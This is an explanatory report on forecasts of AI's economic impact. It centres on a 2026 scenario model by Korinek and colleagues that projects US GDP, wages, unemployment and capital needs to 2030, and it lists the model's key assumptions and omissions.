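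Forecasters underestimated AI's progress by large margins. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected a lower score, but AI reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

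Over shorter periods, forecasters who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for several tests were close to the results. Forecasters expected a top score of 40 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the actual top score was 40.7 percent. The main exception was a test of hacking skills, where forecasts were 20 points too low.

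Todd's misses are also not fully independent, because either of the two main mistakes he describes would make his forecasts for several tests too low at once. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often assumed something between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is steady, a score that goes from 2 to 4 percent in one period tends to go from 10 to 20 percent in a later one, not to 12. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

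This record is good evidence that the people surveyed in 2025 underestimated the chance of rapid AI progress. But correcting that would hardly change the economists' growth forecasts, because they expect rapid progress to add only one percentage point to growth. Raising its probability from 14 to 60 percent would increase their overall forecast by less than half a point.

On the economy, Todd's scoring favours the sober side so far. Like most forecasters, he expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. But this is weak evidence, because many people who expect enormous growth didn't expect any of it by 2026 either. The revenue forecasts are also weak evidence, because a hundred billion dollars is about a third of one percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad.

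The most useful forecasting error was about adoption, the main reason economists gave for expecting modest growth. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the true figure was 5.7 percent. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected AI use to rise from an estimated 3.35 percent of working hours in 2024 to 10.1 percent in 2030. If the two measures are comparable and adoption keeps growing by the same number of percentage points each year, it will pass the 2030 forecast around the end of 2027.

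Adoption will also be a better test than growth when the survey's first forecasts can be checked in 2030. Economists expect growth of 2.5 percent overall and 3.3 percent if AI progress is rapid, a difference that an ordinary recession could hide. They expect AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours if progress is rapid, more than twice their overall forecast.

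## One model that gives both sober and alarming forecasts

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues read the same description of AI and forecast different growth rates, but their answers don't show which step in their reasoning made the difference. With an adjustable model, anyone can change one assumption and see how the forecast changes. Korinek and colleagues published such a model in September 2026, covering the American economy up to 2030. Depending on the settings, GDP ends up 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI.

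The smallest figure is slightly above Acemoglu's forecast, the middle one is close to those of banks and consultants in 2023, and the largest is similar to those in GATE and *AI 2027*. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three figures. One of the five co-authors is Charles Jones, whose weak-links argument is among the main reasons for expecting modest growth.

### How the model works

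The model multiplies exposure, diffusion and the gain per task, as in the basic formula. All three scenarios start from the estimate that, in mid-2026, AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people use it for 10 percent of the work in those tasks. The exposure figure comes from records of how people use Claude. The diffusion figure is a judgement based on Census Bureau surveys, in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues set it lower because firms that use AI do so for only some of their work.

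Other settings determine how much AI disrupts work, including the share of AI use that automates a task instead of helping a worker and the number of new tasks that appear for people each time AI automates one. Only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers, use AI in the model. As employers in those occupations need fewer people, some workers have to look for jobs in construction, care or other physical work. In normal times, an hour spent looking outside one's own group of occupations achieves only as much as ten minutes inside it.

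| Setting for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Diffusion | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Gain per task, in logs | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Value of an hour's search in the other group | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

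The modest values for automation and new tasks resemble the recent past, but the extreme values have no precedent. About half of the conversations in Claude's app already look like automation, as does about three quarters of its use by other companies' software. New tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, then appeared at about half the rate of automation over the next thirty years.

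These are the results for the start of 2030. The wage figures are relative to the path without AI.

| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6 percent | 8.3 percent | 32.4 percent |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
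| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Wages, cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
| Wages, other occupations | 0 | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Labour share | 60 percent | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |

In the extreme scenario, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). Workers as a group gain almost nothing from the larger economy, because 45 percent of an output 1.32 times as large is about the same amount as the 60 percent of the old output they would have had anyway. Owners of capital earn 81 percent more. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income would take transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP,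 about as much as the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare. They calculate that everyone else would still be more than 20 percent ahead, but add that no country has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

### Splitting a twentyfold gap

The basic formula gives these TFP gains for the modest and extreme scenarios:

0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0072

0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144

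The extreme gain is 20 times the modest one. Exposure is 2.5 times as high, diffusion 3 times and the gain per task 2.67 times. Logarithms turn this multiplication into a sum, which makes it possible to say how much of the gap each input causes:

0.92 + 1.10 + 0.98 = 3.00

Exposure therefore accounts for about 31 percent of the gap in logarithms, diffusion for 37 percent and the gain per task for 33 percent. Shares measured in percentage points would be less useful because they would depend on the starting scenario. Raising only exposure in the modest scenario adds 1.1 points to TFP, while lowering only exposure in the extreme scenario removes 8.6 points. Agreement on the value of any one input would still leave about two thirds of the logarithmic gap.

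The formula has no term for automation, but GDP depends on it, because automated work needs more machines and the additional machines raise output. The paper also contains an exact solution for the case where every displaced worker has already moved to a new occupation. Mixing the modest and extreme settings in that solution gives the following changes from the path without AI:

| Exposure, diffusion and gain | Automation and new tasks | GDP | Average wage |
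|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Modest | +1.6 percent | +0.6 percent |
| Modest | Extreme | +3.5 percent | −0.5 percent |
| Extreme | Modest | +24 percent | +17.5 percent |
| Extreme | Extreme | +43 percent | +6.5 percent |

Growth depends mainly on how much work people give to AI and how well AI does it. Automation raises GDP further but lowers the average wage, so someone who hears only a growth forecast could easily guess wrong about pay.

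Korinek and colleagues also ran the model on the answers of 10,980 American adults, whom they surveyed in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will need to find a new job. The median answers are closest to the substantial scenario, with GDP up 8.6 percent and unemployment at 4.6 percent. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the online version where visitors can enter their own settings, rounds these to 10 and 5 percent.

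Members of the public disagree about different things than those that separate the scenarios. If we compare someone at the 25th percentile on exposure, diffusion and the gain per task with someone at the 75th, the gain per task accounts for more than half of the gap between the resulting forecasts. About 30 percent of respondents expect AI to save no time even on a task that suits it, and 49 percent expect it to save at least half the time. Early experiments with writing and customer support are already evidence against the first group's view.

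The exposure answers may also be too high. Respondents judged eight tasks, ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and the median respondent expected AI to manage six of them by 2030. The answers from workers in cognitive occupations imply that AI will be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work, but the same workers put the share at 27 percent when asked about their own jobs. Using 27 percent for all cognitive work would lower the TFP gain in the basic formula from 4.6 to 1.8 percent.

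### Who gets the gain depends on the supply of capital

When AI takes over a task, firms need chips, buildings and electricity in place of a worker. If suppliers can provide these at an unchanged price, the model passes the whole productivity gain on to wages. If they can't, capital becomes scarce, its price rises, and its owners keep much of the gain. The *elasticity of capital supply* measures how much more capital becomes available when the price of using it rises by 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume 3 percent more. For the extreme scenario they also tried other values:

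| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP | Average wage | Yearly return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21 percent | −9 percent | 10.3 percent |
| 3 | +32 percent | +10 percent | 8.3 percent |
| 6 | +37 percent | +18 percent | 7.5 percent |
| Unlimited | +43 percent | +30 percent | 6.5 percent |

AI capability and use are the same in every row, yet the average wage ranges from 9 percent below to 30 percent above the path without AI.

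Scarce capital also affects workers differently here than Flight expected in his reply to Citrini. He thought expensive computing would protect office workers because firms would stop replacing them. In the extreme scenario, firms would hand tasks back to people only if capital became about 2.2 times as expensive relative to labour. In the first row of the table it becomes only about 1.5 times as expensive, so firms keep the machines and pay workers less.

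The assumed value of 3 is half of a long-run estimate. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but they argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which a world market finances and companies can build in a year or two.

A rough calculation suggests that 3 is too generous. In the model, the capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, and in the extreme scenario it ends up 56 percent larger than without AI, so the additional capital is worth about two years of GDP. To build that between mid-2026 and 2030, Americans would have to invest more than half of GDP every year on top of their normal investment, or borrow the difference abroad. The scenario in the first row of the table would still require a third of GDP a year. Even the substantial scenario needs about $4.6 trillion of additional investment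 a year, compared with the $650 billion that Citadel Securities gave for AI investment in early 2026.

Cheaper chips would reduce the bill, but the model omits this effect because it has only one kind of capital. Unless chips become much cheaper, the extreme scenario's GDP seems unreachable by 2030, and the wage loss in the first row is more plausible than the wage gain in the last.

### Pay cuts or unemployment

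Falling demand for cognitive workers can lead to lower pay or to fewer jobs, depending on how quickly pay adjusts. In the model, a gap opens between what cognitive workers earn and the lower wage at which employers would keep all of them. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of this gap is still there after a year. Their other values for the extreme scenario give very different labour markets:

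| Share of the gap left after a year | GDP | Cognitive wage | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +36.6 percent | −42.2 percent | 2.6 percent | 3.1 percent |
| 50 percent | +32.4 percent | −11.5 percent | 17.9 percent | 11.9 percent |
| 75 percent | +30.5 percent | −2.9 percent | 21.7 percent | 13.9 percent |
| 90 percent | +29.2 percent | +2.8 percent | 24.0 percent | 15.2 percent |

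Two economists could agree about AI, and roughly about GDP, while one forecasts unemployment below today's rate and the other forecasts it above 15 percent. The first would also forecast that office workers lose two fifths of their pay.

Economists have found evidence for both slow and fast adjustment of pay. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, which suggests a value near 90 percent. But pay for newly hired workers moves almost in step with productivity, and people who lose a job typically earn 10 to 20 percent less in the next one. Pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, so a large enough shock may speed up the adjustment. In the ADP payroll records, employment of young people in exposed occupations has fallen while their base salaries have kept growing at the usual rate. If AI is the cause, pay has so far adjusted slowly.

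Korinek and colleagues mention one more combination only in a footnote. It keeps the substantial scenario's exposure, diffusion and gain per task, but uses the extreme values for automation, new tasks and job search, and sets the elasticity of capital supply to 1. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario's 8.3 percent. But total labour income falls by 4.3 percent of GDP, or about 7 percent of what workers would otherwise have earned. Compensating the cognitive occupations would take 84 percent of the GDP gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario. This is the so-so automation that Acemoglu and Restrepo warn about. A bank's growth forecast of about 8 percent could therefore accompany either a small rise or a substantial fall in workers' income.

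### How to compare two studies that disagree

The same steps work for other pairs of studies:

1. Decide which outcome is in dispute, and convert both results to the same units and the same date.
2. Write both calculations with the same formula.
3. Swap one assumption at a time, starting from each study in turn.
4. Rank the assumptions by how much they change the disputed outcome.
5. Look for evidence on the assumption at the top of the list.
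6. Name something observable that should look different depending on which study is right.

Acemoglu's labour saving of 27 percent is 0.31 in logs, which raises his TFP gain from 0.66 to about 0.8 percent. The substantial scenario's gain is 3.2 percent, four times as large. The gap would be wider if both figures were for the same year, because his is for 2034 and the scenario's is for 2030.

| Input | Acemoglu | Substantial scenario | Share of the gap |
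|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.23 | 0.40 | 39 percent |
| Exposure | 0.20 | 0.30 | 28 percent |
| Gain per task, in logs | 0.31 | 0.45 | 25 percent |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.60 | 8 percent |

Diffusion matters most, but neither figure for it is well supported. Acemoglu's comes from a study of image recognition, and the scenario's is an assumption. In the scenario, diffusion passes Acemoglu's 23 percent around the middle of 2028, six years before his forecast ends, so measuring it that year would be a good test of the two figures. The labour share matters little, though estimates of it vary. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) puts it at a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, well below the 60 percent in the model.

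The steps can also explain why the economist Charles Jones seems to contradict himself. Conversable Economist reports his calculation that GDP would rise by only 19 percent even if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he puts at half of the economy's inputs. Yet in the extreme scenario he co-authored, AI does less than half of cognitive work and GDP rises by 32 percent. The weak-links formula gives 19 percent when σ is 0.2 and nothing else adjusts. The scenario sets σ at 0.5, at which output would double if half of all tasks became free, and adds a much larger capital stock. The two figures therefore come from different assumptions about substitution and investment, and Jones need not have changed his view of AI.

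Which assumptions matter most depends on the outcome in dispute. For GDP, they are exposure, diffusion and the gain per task. For the average wage in the extreme scenario, the supply of capital makes a difference of almost 40 percentage points. The speed at which pay adjusts has a very large effect on unemployment but changes GDP by only a few points.

Anton Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities and use are growing. The scenarios' own curves imply the following shares of the work people did before AI:

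| Share of work done with AI | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4 percent | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 4 percent |
| Substantial | 1.4 percent | 2.8 percent | 5.3 percent | 12 percent |
| Extreme | 1.4 percent | 4.5 percent | 11.6 percent | 30 percent |

AI's share should therefore grow by about a third, double, or more than triple in a single year. GDP would be a poorer guide in 2027 because a recession or an oil shock could hide the difference between these outcomes.

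AI use has to be measured the same way each year, because existing measures disagree badly. By Todd's count, people already used AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the modest scenario reaches in 2030. Korinek and colleagues count assistive use at half weight and rarely used tasks at zero, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, gives another measure, from the payments company Ramp. In August 2026, 56.1 percent of the businesses Ramp tracks paid for AI, up only 0.4 points in a month but about three times the share in the Census Bureau's survey.

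### What the model leaves out

The model can't test Citrini's scenario because it has no feedback from layoffs to spending. According to Anthropic, economists who read a draft also wanted it to be clearer that the model omits data-centre spending, which raises demand. The two omissions push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* adds that the model has no AI bubble that could burst. At the online version's outer limits, the economy is 50 percent larger and unemployment is almost 30 percent.

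The model also assumes that robots don't improve quickly. This matters most in the extreme scenario, where displaced office workers can move to physical jobs that pay a third more than they would without AI. Better robots would raise output but remove that option, which is one reason the forecasts stop in 2030.

Dividing workers into only two groups understates their losses. In the model, anyone who moves to the other group immediately earns its full wage, so an accountant who becomes an electrician is paid like an experienced electrician. In studies of real job losses, people who change occupation suffer some of the largest pay cuts.

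Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. In the model they nearly always shrink, because σ is 0.5. If AI makes a lawyer's contract reviews cheaper, clients order more of them, but only enough to use up half the time saved. With σ above 1, they would order so many that firms would need more lawyers, unless AI automated a lot of the work. Johnston and Makridis found rising employment where AI probably needs a person to work with it, which gives this criticism some support.

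Faster research adds little to growth in any scenario. Even in the extreme one, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. AI raises research spending only in proportion to GDP, because research takes the same slowly rising share of GDP with or without AI. New ideas also get harder to find. The assumed gain per task already includes any acceleration of AI research itself. Several reviewers thought this approach underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

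Others thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment, while some found the modest one too low given the existing data. Nolan reports that the economists Ben Moll, one of the reviewers, and Alex Imas reject double-digit growth within the next decade. Moll says such growth would require automation to spread faster than ever before, people to keep spending on what AI makes cheap, enough demand for all the new output, no major AI-related cyber incidents, and AI that improves itself. The extreme scenario assumes the unprecedented pace of automation, sufficient demand and no major incidents, so its 15 percent growth is no evidence against Moll.

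He suspects that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own corner of the economy. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Dario Amodei's forecast of about 10 to 15 percent growth a year, and the extreme scenario from his company, Anthropic, reaches the top of that range. An AI company has obvious reasons to publish large numbers, but Anthropic's economists don't simply follow Amodei, its chief executive. Fortune (2026) described Peter McCrory, another co-author, as insisting that AI hasn't yet disrupted the job market, while Amodei warned that severe disruption was coming fast. The paper also includes every equation and setting, so economists who distrust Anthropic can rerun the model with their own numbers.
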